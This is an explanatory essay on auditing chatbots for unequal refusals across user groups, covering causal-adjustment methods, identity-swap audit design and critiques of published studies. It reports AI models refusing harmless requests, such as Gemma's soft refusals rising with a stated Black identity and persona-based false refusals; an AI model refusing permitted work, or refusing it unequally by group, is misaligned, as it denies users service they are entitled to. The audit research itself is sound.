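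*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) subtracts from each number in the embedding the part that the treatment predicts. This can go wrong, as the invented log shows. Suppose the embedding is a single number, 1 for a sensitive request and 0 for a benign one. Its average is 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. Subtracting these averages gives 0.9 and −0.1 for A's requests, and 0.7 and −0.3 for B's. The edited number is uncorrelated with the group, so a linear regression that controls for it returns the raw gap of 8.2 points. A flexible learner does no better, because each of the four values identifies the group.

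The method reduced bias in its own simulations, but the conditions were favourable. A language model had written stronger and weaker versions of the same base texts, so there was little information about confounders to lose. The simulated outcomes also depended on the edited embeddings instead of the original ones.

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data*, propose a more careful way to separate signal from content. They used 232,089 Instagram posts by beauty influencers to estimate how darker skin affects likes. Skin tone is part of the image, just as dialect is part of a request. Double machine learning with controls from a standard image model estimated a loss of 1,455 likes, but it predicted likes slightly worse than guessing the average would (R² of −0.003).

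They then made a copy of each image with the skin tone changed, and trained a model to represent the two versions almost identically while still predicting likes. With these controls, R² for likes rose to 0.63 and the estimated loss shrank to 522 likes, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1,070 to a gain of 26. Without this training, deleting the direction in which the two versions differed removed the information about skin tone but also ruined the prediction of likes.

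The improvement in R² may be partly spurious because Liu and colleagues trained their representation to predict likes and describe cross-fitting only for the later estimation step. Still, the idea suits dialects and languages well. An auditor could rewrite each request in the other dialect, or translate it, and train the representation to discard the difference. The rewritten copies are used only for training, so a few bad ones do less harm than they would as controls. Systematic errors, such as always mistranslating a drug's name, would still train the representation to discard content that matters.

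### Comparing only the requests that both groups send

A common response to poor overlap is trimming, or dropping requests with extreme propensities, such as those below 0.1 or above 0.9. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of requests that remains cannot exceed the error rate of the best possible group classifier divided by the cut-off. If a classifier identifies the group correctly 99% of the time, at most 0.01 / 0.1, or 10%, of the requests can remain. Trimming also changes the effect being estimated, unless the effect is the same for every request.

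Trimming requests with extreme propensities may be acceptable when those requests are about subjects that only one group raises, but it makes no sense when the propensities are extreme because of dialect. The remaining requests, such as "weather tomorrow", would contain no dialect for the chatbot to react to, so the estimate would be close to zero however badly the chatbot treated the dialect. In the comparison of English with Portuguese, hardly anything would be left except fragments such as pasted computer code. An auditor who wants to trim should therefore calculate the propensities from the rewritten or translated text.

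Zhang and Cai shorten the text instead of the log by selecting a small set of words. They then check whether the errors in predicting treatment and outcome from those words are independent of each other. If the errors are not independent, the selected words have left something out. The check assumes that the random variation in the outcome is the same for every text, and Zhang and Cai caution that yes-or-no outcomes may need different assumptions. Since refusals vary more for some requests than for others, the check could raise false alarms in an audit.

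### Checking the overlap

The simplest check is a histogram of the cross-fitted propensities for each group. If A's requests pile up near 0 and B's near 1, few requests are comparable across the groups. The propensity model's accuracy in predicting the group is a similar check that gives a single number. D'Amour and colleagues show that if all the true propensities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, no classifier can be right more than 90% of the time. The effective sample size shows how much the estimate relies on a few requests. The table gives these measures for logs of 20,000 requests, half from each group, with the same unexplained variation in refusals as the invented log.

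| Group propensities | Best possible accuracy | Standard error of θ | Effective size of A's 10,000 requests, reweighted to B's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4375 and 0.75 (invented log) | 60% | 0.38 | 6,900 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 90% | 0.61 | 1,200 |
| 0.02 and 0.98 | 98% | 1.3 | 210 |
| 0.001 and 0.999 | 99.9% | 5.8 | 10 |

The auditor also needs to know why the group is predictable. In the invented log, the auditor can predict the group with 60% accuracy from whether a request is sensitive. If using an embedding of the same requests raises accuracy to 98%, the improvement comes from wording or from finer differences in content. Rewriting the requests and predicting the group again helps show which. If accuracy falls to 62%, the improvement came from wording. If it stays at 98%, either the groups ask for different things or the rewritten requests still contain traces of the dialect.

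Good overlap does not show that the adjustment worked. In Neubrander and colleagues' simulations, LEACE produced almost no extreme propensities because it had erased the confounders. The auditor should therefore also run the balance check on hand-labelled requests. The auditor can also compare the predicted group across pairs of requests that differ only in dialect. If the prediction changes a lot within pairs, the controls still contain the dialect signal.

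### When content and wording cannot be separated

All these remedies require that the signal can change while the content stays the same. Imai and Nakamura call this condition separability. They simulated a violation of it by defining the treatment and the confounder as topics with many words in common. Every method they tried, including their own, performed poorly, and the results got worse as the confounding grew stronger.

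Some requests inherently violate separability. If a user asks for corrections to a poem in Singapore English, the dialect is central to the request, and correcting a version in standard English would be a different task. The same is true of a request to proofread a letter in Portuguese. Self-descriptions often affect the right answer, as in "I'm Muslim. Can I inject insulin while fasting?" In other cases the content reveals the group. A question that begins "I'm 30 weeks pregnant" suggests that the user is a woman, and no man could send the same request about himself. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that when a propensity is exactly 0 or 1, the missing outcome is philosophically difficult even to think about.

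When the words that reveal a user's group also bear on the answer, an auditor can report how often the chatbot refuses but can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of the group signal. The estimate of disparate treatment should therefore cover only requests where the signal is irrelevant to the answer, such as a question about resetting a router from someone who mentions being Muslim.

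Imai and Nakamura suggest a direct test of separability. A person or a language model changes only the signal in each text, and the researcher collects new outcomes and checks whether the estimated effect stays the same. This is expensive when the outcomes are voters' ratings of candidates, but much cheaper with a chatbot, because the auditor can send it the altered requests.

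## Sending the same request under different user identities

A counterfactual audit avoids the overlap problem because the auditor sends every request under both identities. It is hard, however, to convey the identity realistically and to show that the chatbot reacted to the group and not just to a few changed words.

### Choosing the requests

The sample of requests determines which average the audit estimates. In the invented example, a random sample of B's requests estimates the 2.6-point effect, and a random sample of the whole log estimates the 2.4-point effect. If the prompts come from a public log such as WildChat, the results apply to the requests that visitors to that site make.

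Some requests aren't suitable for an identity swap. If a user asks for help with a letter signed "Maria", adding a stored name of "John" gives the chatbot conflicting signals. Eloundou and colleagues therefore dropped the few prompts that mentioned the user's name or stated or implied the user's gender or race. As in an analysis of logs, the auditor should also drop requests whose correct answer depends on the user's group.

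Refusals are rare in ordinary traffic, so over-representing sensitive requests helps. In the invented example, 30% of B's requests are sensitive. Raising that share to half in the sample gives the same precision with about a fifth fewer requests, but the auditor then has to weight the results back to 70% benign and 30% sensitive.

### Choosing and placing the signal

Names are the easiest identity signal to swap. For gender, Eloundou and colleagues used 15 female and 15 male names from American birth records. Each name belonged to more than 500,000 people born since 1960, over 98% of them of one sex. For race, they took 320 names from earlier research.

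An audit needs several names per group because each name has its own associations. When a user called Chiquita asked for a couplet, ChatGPT wrote about bananas, probably because Chiquita is also a banana brand. Suppose refusal rates vary with a standard deviation of 1 point among names from the same group. Comparing one name from each group then gives a standard error of at least 1.4 points, however many requests the auditor sends. With 15 names per group, the part of the standard error due to differences between names falls to about 0.4 points.

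A stated biography can convey membership in groups that names don't indicate, such as people with a disability. The two biographies being compared should have the same form, such as "I'm from country A" and "I'm from country B". In a side experiment, Eloundou and colleagues compared the profile "I'm a woman. I live in Canada" with "I live in Canada" alone, so the presence of an extra sentence could account for some of the difference they measured.

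The placement of the identity signal also matters. ChatGPT can receive a name through its Memory feature or through Custom Instructions, a user-written profile. Across 66 tasks, both routes produced harmful gender stereotypes in much the same tasks (a correlation of 0.94), but the rates were roughly twice as high with Memory. The system message that accompanies Custom Instructions says the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain part of the difference. An auditor should put the signal wherever the real product would put it, because a signal added to the user's message becomes part of the request, and the chatbot may treat it as relevant to the answer.

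To vary the dialect, the auditor has to rewrite every request, and speakers of the dialect should check a sample of the rewrites for changes in content. Merely telling the chatbot that the user speaks Singapore English doesn't test how it reacts to the dialect itself.

Everything except the identity signal has to stay the same. *No for Some, Yes for Others* found that the choice of model affected refusals of harmless requests most, followed by the task, the persona in the prompt and the wording of the prompt. The auditor should therefore use the same model version, system prompt and settings for both identities, and report them. Each request should start a new conversation. The two versions of each request should go out in random order over the same days, in case the provider updates the model during the audit.

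### The paired estimator

Suppose the auditor sends n requests and collects the same number of replies to each under both identities. For request i, let

dᵢ = (share of replies refused as B) − (share of replies refused as A).

The estimated effect is the average of the dᵢ, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. With one reply per identity, dᵢ is 1 if the chatbot refuses only the B version, −1 if it refuses only the A version, and 0 if it refuses both or neither. If the chatbot refuses only the B version for 30 of 1,000 requests and only the A version for 10, the estimated effect is 2.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.63 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 3.2. The standard error should be clustered by user if some users contributed several requests. It should also account for variation between names.

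The auditor can hide the user's identity from whoever labels the replies by replacing any mention of the user's name with a placeholder, as Eloundou and colleagues did. People should also check a sample of the labels that contains enough refusals. For *Dialect vs Demographics*, reviewers checked equal numbers of predicted refusals and predicted non-refusals, drawn evenly from both models and all subject areas. To estimate overall error rates from such a sample, the auditor has to reweight it to match the proportions in the full data.

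### How many requests a 2-point gap needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

n = 7.85 × (variance of dᵢ) / gap².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With one reply per identity, the variance is the share of requests with different outcomes under the two identities, minus the squared gap. The table shows the number of requests needed if the chatbot refuses 10.4% of requests as A and 12.4% as B.

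| Refused only as B | Refused only as A | Different outcomes | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 2% | 385 |
| 3% | 1% | 4% | 780 |
| 6% | 4% | 10% | 1,950 |
| 9.5% | 7.5% | 17% | 3,330 |
| Different requests for each identity | | | 3,960 per identity |

How much pairing helps depends on how random the refusals are. If every sensitive request has about a 30% chance of refusal on each attempt, about 17% of pairs will differ, mostly by chance, and pairing will help little. If the chatbot consistently refuses the same 30% of sensitive requests, far fewer pairs will differ. Recent models are probably closer to the second case, since *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found few mixed replies. A pilot with a few hundred requests would show which row of the table applies.

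Sending as many different requests as possible, each once per identity, is the most efficient use of a fixed number of replies. In the 17% row, collecting five replies per identity would cut the requests needed from 3,330 to about 670 if the effect is similar across requests, but the total number of replies would stay at about 6,700. Repeated replies are still worth collecting when suitable requests are scarce, or to measure how often the chatbot changes its decision on identical input.

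### OpenAI's study of user names

Eloundou and colleagues describe their work at OpenAI as the first large-scale fairness evaluation based on real chats. They used 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers sent between late 2023 and early January 2024. A language model sorted the prompts into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. The researchers then generated new replies using two random names per group, which gave four comparisons for each prompt.

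GPT-4o compared the replies. For gender, it classified each pair by whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, the reverse would, or neither would. The instructions did not state who had received which reply. When an earlier version did, GPT-4o labelled nearly every difference harmful, often even after the researchers had swapped the groups. It also tended to favour an answer because of its position, so it compared each pair in both orders.

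Random variation can look like stereotyping. One prompt asked for project ideas for "ECE", which ChatGPT sometimes interpreted as education and sometimes as engineering. If it chose each meaning half the time for everyone, the woman would get education projects and the man engineering projects in a quarter of the pairs, and the reverse would happen in another quarter. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this case.

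On random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for stories, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated with human ratings at 0.86. For comparisons of Hispanic and white names, the correlation was only 0.34, so the results on race are less reliable. The study found no significant differences in the quality of replies.

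As a side check, the researchers separated refusals from the other replies and looked for differences in refusal rates by task, but the paper gives no refusal rates for any group. They separated refusals because ChatGPT sometimes refused a request under one name and not the other by chance, and GPT-4o was likely to rate such pairs as harmful bias. These chance differences can hide a small effect. If ChatGPT refuses 1% of requests at random under each name, about 2% of pairs will differ, and detecting a net effect of 0.1 percentage points takes about 155,000 pairs.

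According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the method became part of the company's standard model evaluations. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, a report on the model's safety, includes a first-person fairness evaluation. A separate OpenAI test from 2025 does include unnecessary refusals of political questions among its five measures, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, but it varies the political slant of the question, not the identity of the user.

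### When any change of wording changes the answer

Changing "he" to "she" in a prompt changes a person's gender, but it also changes the text, and language models can react to almost any change in text. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that every such edit is a compound treatment, which changes both the group and incidental wording. There are many ways to express a person's gender, and each might affect the model differently. A different response after one edit therefore doesn't show that the model reacted to gender.

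In a test on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis, swapping the gender words changed the answers of a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence, which altered about as many words, changed the answers in 14.1% of cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). A model with 70 billion parameters changed its answers less often, in 7.4% of cases after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), so the larger model may have reacted slightly to gender.

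Yang and colleagues also revisited MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators had concluded that gender and writing style influence the medical advice that models give. Yang and colleagues tested two Llama models on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They made four kinds of edit, two to gender and two to style, and used five measures of change, for 120 tests against paraphrases. Only five tests were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for the smaller model's reaction to "colorful" language, such as exclamations and words like "really".

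None of the gender tests was significant, but 100 descriptions are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If 10% of pairs have different outcomes, a sample of 100 has an 80% chance of detecting a gender gap only if the gap is larger than about 8 points, and correcting for multiple testing raises that threshold.

The method did find gender bias in a larger test, where two Qwen3 models read 4,472 biographies and classified each person as a professor or a nurse. Rewriting a biography to be about a woman lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%. Yet this altered the larger model's choice only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because most biographies were far from the borderline between the two answers.

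Yang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the model's probabilities for each answer, not just its final choice. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85% is a real change, even though "yes" remains the more likely answer. Developers of commercial chatbots often don't reveal these probabilities, and the probability of a single next word means little for an open-ended reply. An auditor can instead estimate the probability of a refusal by collecting many replies to the same request.

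### Building a paraphrase baseline

A paraphrase baseline shows how much the chatbot's behaviour changes when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Adapted to refusals, the procedure of Yang and colleagues is as follows:

1. For each request, measure what share of the tokens the identity edit changes.
2. Ask a language model to paraphrase the original request, keeping its meaning and changing the same share of tokens.
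3. Send the original, the edited version and the paraphrase to the chatbot, and collect the same number of replies to each.
4. For each request, record how much the outcome changed after the identity edit and after the paraphrase. Subtract the second figure from the first and test whether the average difference is above zero.

In one example, a gender swap changed a single token out of 58, so the matching paraphrase changed only "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache". On the question of whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of the answers, while those that changed 60% altered 14%. If the edits weren't matched in size, a heavy paraphrase could hide a real reaction to a small identity edit, and a light paraphrase could exaggerate the effect of a large one.

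Large edits are hard to match with paraphrases. With up to 50 attempts per paraphrase, Yang and colleagues came within half a percentage point of the target for 97.5% of the edits that changed at most 5% of the tokens, but for only 22% of those that changed more than 20%. An auditor who rewrites requests in a dialect will often have this problem.

If a name in the chatbot's memory signals the user's identity, the auditor can compare the effect of swapping names across groups, such as Emily for Andrew, with the effect of swapping names within a group, such as Emily for Sarah. Paraphrasing the request would be the wrong comparison because the request itself doesn't change.

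Repeated replies to the unchanged request are not a sufficient baseline. In the MedPerturb data, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model produced more change than resampling, but only two of these exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any measure. The two comparisons used different statistical tests, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to two.

Paraphrases can also change the meaning by accident, for example by making a patient sound less reliable. The identity edit must then have a larger effect to be distinguishable from rewording. Failing to distinguish the two does not show that the chatbot ignores the group.

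### Changed decisions and directional gaps

The flip rate is the share of requests for which the chatbot's decision changes, in either direction. A refusal gap counts only the net change. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 requests under an A name, then replaces it with a B name, and separately paraphrases the requests:

| Change | Answered before, refused after | Refused before, answered after | Flip rate | Change in refusal rate |
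|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name replaced by B name | 800 | 600 | 14% | +2 points |
| Request paraphrased | 700 | 700 | 14% | 0 |

The B name causes 200 extra refusals, and the 2-point gap is more than five standard errors from zero. An auditor who looked only at flip rates would miss this and conclude that the name matters no more than a paraphrase. The paired estimator measures the gap, so it should be the main result in an audit of disparate treatment. The flip rate is still useful for showing how erratic the chatbot is.

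This distinction limits what we can conclude from another of Yang and colleagues' results. DiscrimEval is a set of invented decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Across 70 of these decisions, describing the person as Black instead of white almost tripled the odds of a yes from the larger Llama model. None of the 14 comparisons by race, gender or age differed significantly from paraphrasing, but the tests measured only the size of the changes, not their direction. Paraphrases can cause large changes in both directions that mostly cancel out on average, so the result doesn't rule out a consistent preference for some groups.

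A directional gap can still come from incidental wording if the auditor expresses the identity in only one way. "I'm from country B" might produce more refusals than a stored note with the same information. The auditor should express each identity in several ways and check that the gap stays similar. Yang and colleagues mention this as another established remedy for compound treatments.

### How well an audit reflects real use

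Even a well-designed audit can test a signal that chatbots rarely receive. In 2024, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of chats, according to Eloundou and colleagues. If a name raised the refusal rate by 2 points whenever it was available, the average increase across all chats would be only 0.3 points. Few users state their gender or race in a first message, but every message has a language and writing style that may suggest something about the sender.

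Invented prompts may not resemble what people actually ask. Eloundou and colleagues mixed 18,900 DiscrimEval prompts with 18,900 real chat prompts and had an algorithm divide their embeddings into two clusters. Without knowing where the prompts came from, the algorithm separated the invented ones from the real ones with at least 99.7% accuracy. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a result from one kind of prompt will hold for the other, although this doesn't prove that models treat groups differently in the two settings.

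Replies may also depend on whether a request goes through a programming interface (API), which auditors usually use, or through a web page or app, which most people use. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the API and the web page in October 2025. By GPT-4o's ratings, the web reply was more heavily moderated in 18% of pairs for each chatbot, while the API reply was more heavily moderated in 9% of pairs for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. "Moderated" includes warnings and evasions as well as refusals.

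The evidence for a difference is fairly weak. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 about one time in eight. The human annotators found much smaller differences, 6% against 4% for Gemini and 3% against 1% for ChatGPT. Claude Haiku, another model judge, found very large differences in the same direction, but a trained classifier rated Gemini's API replies as moderated more often than its web replies. Lipphardt and colleagues collected only one reply per statement and route, so they could not measure how much replies vary when both stay the same. They also included no harmless statements for comparison.

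An audit through the API may not measure what ordinary users experience, since the web page can have its own system prompt and filters. Eloundou and colleagues published the system messages from their study so that others could approximate ChatGPT through the API, though they say researchers cannot perfectly reproduce Memory this way. Auditors can also repeat part of the audit on the web page, but this may be slow. Lipphardt and colleagues had to enter each statement by hand because they could not automate their web queries.

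## What published audits found about refusals across user groups

Published experiments on unequal refusals change one of three things: the information given to the chatbot about the user, the persona assigned to the chatbot, or the group that the request is about. Only the first can reveal disparate treatment, because changing the persona or the subject changes the request itself. All these experiments used fixed sets of prompts, so none measures how often real users from different groups receive refusals.

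### Stated race and dialect in Gemma 3

*Dialect vs Demographics* has the most detailed recent figures on refusals by user group. The study gave two open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". Each sentence followed an instruction to respond in one sentence. The prompts had six versions. In three, the user first introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other three had no introduction and gave the instruction in standard English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singapore English. Qwen never refused, so the refusal results are only for Gemma. Each row of the table covers 2,201 prompts.

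| Version of the prompt | Soft refusals | Hard refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction as a Black man | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| Introduction as a White man | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Introduction as a Singaporean man | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| No introduction, AAVE | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| No introduction, standard English | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| No introduction, Singapore English | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

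Gemma refused 182 more prompts when the introduction said "Black" instead of "White", a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The paper's regression, which allows for differences between prompts, estimates the gap at 7.5 points. Sampling error can't explain a gap this large, because its standard error is at most about 1.2 points. This limit holds because Gemma's decisions varied across the six versions for only 706 prompts, so the Black and White versions can differ on at most that many.

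Two other figures in the paper make the gap look larger. Among the 706 prompts with mixed decisions, the gap is about 26 points, but only because this subset excludes every prompt that Gemma treated the same way in all six versions. The paper also concludes that a stated Black identity raised the odds of refusal by 400%, whereas the counts in the table imply 56%. The 400% figure appears to come from a regression with a separate baseline for each prompt. Such a regression estimates the change in odds for a single prompt, which can be much larger than the change in the overall odds.

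Almost 98% of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were soft, typically requests for the full prompt or statements that it did not understand. Counting only the 38 hard refusals would reverse the result, with 15 for the White introduction and 7 for the Black one. But a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

The paper attributes the soft refusals to safety training that reacts to identity words. It points out that the prompts were identical, so a real need for clarification would have been equally common for every identity. This is good evidence that the introduction caused the difference, but it does not show that safety training was responsible. An introduction may also lead Gemma to treat the exchange as a conversation, in which an unfinished sentence looks like a message sent too early. In one reply to the Black sales executive, Gemma completed the sentence, offered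 to say more and wished him luck with his sales work.

This explanation does not account for the gap between Black and White users, which is unequal service whatever its cause. But it affects what a developer should do, because relaxing safety training would not help a model that is confused by sentence fragments. It also makes the result harder to apply to ordinary use, where people mostly send complete requests. Gemma also refused less often with the Singaporean introduction than with the White one, which is further evidence against the idea that it penalises minority identities in general.

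### Did dialect lower refusals?

The paper's best-known claim is that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that brings refusals close to zero. This claim rests on comparing dialect prompts, which had no introduction, with prompts that stated an identity in an introduction. The right comparison is with standard English prompts that also had no introduction. Gemma refused 4.5% of those and 5.4% of the AAVE prompts, a difference of 19 refusals. AAVE therefore did not lower refusals, and the increase is within the range of chance, with a standard error of about 0.7 points if we treat the two sets of replies as independent.

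The Singapore English instruction made a difference of 3.7 points, well beyond sampling error. But the study used only one such instruction, and it differed from the standard one in more than dialect. It included a statement that the user needed help and used the word "answer" instead of "response". A standard English instruction with the same changes might have had the same effect. Testing more Wikipedia sentences would not settle the question because they would all follow the same instruction.

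The paper also concludes that dialect made Gemma less cautious about sensitive subjects. When users stated their identity, Gemma was 8.2 percentage points more likely to refuse political prompts than prompts about gender, and this difference disappeared in the prompts without an introduction. However, the regression groups the standard English control with the two dialects, so the change may have come from dropping the introduction rather than from dialect.

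Introducing the user as a White sales executive raised the refusal rate by 16 points over the control, about twice the effect of changing "White" to "Black". The dialect prompts also asked for help but rarely led to refusals, so the request for help is unlikely to have caused the increase. The user's stated race, gender and job remain possible causes. To separate them, the study would have needed an introduction that gave the job without the race. It would also have needed introductions written in dialect, since no prompt combined a stated identity with a dialect.

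The paper warns that a chatbot could apply the same penalty in every later conversation if it stored a user's race in its memory. This is plausible but untested. The paper describes the biography as part of the system prompt, but its printed templates run the biography together with the instruction. Where a signal is placed can change its effect, so an auditor would have to repeat the test with a real memory feature.

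### Harmless advice and exam questions

An audit reveals little about unequal refusals if it uses only requests that chatbots almost never refuse. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) sent 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B. Before each request, the user stated their age group, their gender and whether they were an immigrant or born in the United States, which gave eight identities. Neither model refused any of the 240 combinations of request and identity.

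The paper's conclusion that modern language models give all these groups equal access is broader than its evidence supports. With no refusals in 30 independent requests, the true refusal rate for an identity could still be nearly 10%. If a chatbot refused 2% of A's benign requests and 4% of B's, as in the invented log, an auditor who sent 30 requests under each identity would see no refusals for either group about one time in six. The researchers also chose requests that avoided sensitive subjects, and they tested a version of GPT-4 from January 2024.

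Amiri-Margavi and colleagues argue that inequality has moved from refusals to tone. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might", with younger US-born men than with older US-born women (p = 0.012). But they ran 224 tests, comparing 28 pairs of identities on four measures for each of two models, and did not correct for multiple testing. Chance alone would make about 11 of these tests significant at the 5% level, so the difference in tone may not be real.

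An earlier study by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara found unequal treatment on harmless questions. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics*, they placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. The models withheld information and made mistakes more often when the biography described a user with little education, weak English or origins outside the United States.

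Multiple-choice questions suit this kind of test because the right answer is the same for everyone. The biographies are less well controlled. A language model wrote some of them, using descriptions such as "very uneducated", and the researchers adapted others from the biographies of real PhD students from the United States, Iran and China. As a result, the biographies differ in style and detail as well as in the user's background.

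The language of a request can also signal the user's group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) cites Shen and colleagues (2024), who found that models' accuracy at refusing unsafe requests varied with the language of the prompt.

### Politics and football fans in GPT-3.5

The largest gaps between user groups come from an experiment on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) simulated users who introduced themselves before making a sensitive request. ChatGPT wrote the introductions, five for each group. Some requests were for prohibited information, such as how people cheat on tests, and others were for left-wing or right-wing arguments and policies.

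GPT-3.5 refused more often when the request conflicted with the user's stated politics:

| Request | Conservative users | Liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning | 68% | 40% |

Averaged over both types of request, refusal rates were almost the same, at 56% for conservatives and 58% for liberals. An audit that reported only these averages would have missed gaps of about 30 points in opposite directions. Gaps like these can also cancel out in the coefficient of a partially linear model.

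These rates do not describe ordinary political requests, even for GPT-3.5, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused for some but not all of 22 trial introductions. Removing requests that the model always answers or always refuses is an efficient way to find unequal treatment, but it makes the gaps much larger than they would be in a random sample.

The same study found smaller differences by age, gender and ethnicity. GPT-3.5 refused requests for prohibited information more often for female users than for male users, and more often for Asian-American users than for other ethnic groups. There is some reason to doubt the gender result, because the introductions ChatGPT wrote for female users often included phrases such as "as a woman", while those for male users did not mention gender explicitly. The two sets therefore differ in more than the user's gender.

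Li and colleagues partly checked for differences in wording by generating a second set of introductions for Black users and for White users. Refusals of requests for prohibited information differed significantly between two sets for the same race, but refusals of political requests did not. Wording could therefore explain some of the demographic gaps in refusals of prohibited information, but it is much less likely to explain the 30-point political gaps.

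The football result in the title is the weakest of the three. GPT-3.5 refused Los Angeles Chargers fans most often for every type of request, 5 to 10 points more than Philadelphia Eagles fans. Across teams, the more conservative a team's real fans were, the more closely GPT-3.5's refusals resembled those for openly conservative users (a correlation of 0.42). GPT-3.5 may have inferred politics from a favourite team, but fans' conservatism accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between teams.

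More recent tests don't show whether current models still do this. The audit of career advice found no refusals for any identity, but it included no political requests and did not state the user's politics. OpenAI's 2025 test of political bias did not vary the user's politics either. A direct follow-up would give current models the same political requests with liberal and conservative introductions.

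### Personas that the model has to imitate

*No for Some, Yes for Others* measured false refusals (refusals of harmless requests) in 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 15 personas. The prompts asked, for example, whether a Black person would classify a text as offensive. Such a prompt contains no information about the user. The model has to predict someone's judgement from their race, religion, gender or disability alone, and a refusal may be a reasonable way to avoid stereotyping.

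The task made a large difference. On average, the models refused 14.7% of prompts about offensiveness, 5.6% of those about politeness and 1.4% of those about whether one sentence follows logically from another. Averaged over the first two tasks and all the models, refusal rates for the personas were as follows:

| Persona | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Black person | 14.7% |
| White person | 12.3% |
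| Transgender woman | 8.4% |
| Muslim | 8.3% |
| Transgender man | 8.3% |
| Christian | 5.6% |
| Woman | 4.5% |
| Man | 4.3% |
| Able-bodied person | 4.2% |

The White persona had the second-highest refusal rate, although the paper describes the pattern as a failure of fairness towards vulnerable groups. Any mention of being Black or White seems to have made refusals much more likely. Models still refused the Black persona more often than the White one, by about 6 points in the Llama models that refused most and by 3.5 points in Gemma 2.

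On the offensiveness task, newer Llama and Qwen models refused less often than older ones, but a newer Gemma model refused more often. The refusal rate fell from 87% for Llama2-13B to 23% for Llama3-8B and 0.1% for Llama3.2-3B. For the largest Qwen model, it fell from 17% in version 1.5 to zero in version 2.5. Gemma's rate rose from 0.2% for the first-generation 7-billion-parameter model to 13% for the second-generation 9-billion-parameter model. All these models were released in 2024 or earlier.

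Wording had the smallest effect on refusals in the study's overall ranking, but that ranking averages over models that reacted to wording in opposite ways. About a third of the prompts left the answer format open, while the rest required only a label. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the open prompts and 17% of all prompts, so nearly all its refusals must have come from the open ones. The same is true of Gemma2-9B, with 40% and 13%. Llama2-13B refused the open prompts less often than the others, with 74% for open prompts and 87% overall. For Qwen and Gemma, requiring a label almost eliminated refusals, a bigger effect than the persona had in most models.

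### Groups and dialects inside the request

The group a request is about can also change the chance of a refusal. Khorramrouz and Levy took 800 templates for hostile requests, such as a request for a dialogue that belittles a group. They filled in each template with each of 41 groups, defined by nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

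Refusal rates for Mexicans were among the three highest of the 21 nationalities in every model, while those for Americans, Canadians and the French were among the lowest. Among religious groups, all the models refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists. They refused less often when the target was heterosexual people than when it was people of any other sexual orientation. Llama and Gemini refused most often for transgender people and least often for men and women, but GPT-4o's refusal rates did not differ significantly by gender.

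These gaps have the opposite meaning from gaps between users. Models should refuse requests for abuse, so a lower refusal rate for a target group means the models protect that group less. An auditor comparing user groups should treat the target of the abuse as part of the request's content.

The target matters less often when a model refuses more consistently. Counts in the paper's appendix imply that GPT-4o refused 644 of the 800 templates for all five genders, compared with 301 for Llama. Gender could therefore have affected whether GPT-4o refused outright in at most 156 templates. Nationality could have affected more, since GPT-4o refused only 430 templates for all 21 nationalities.

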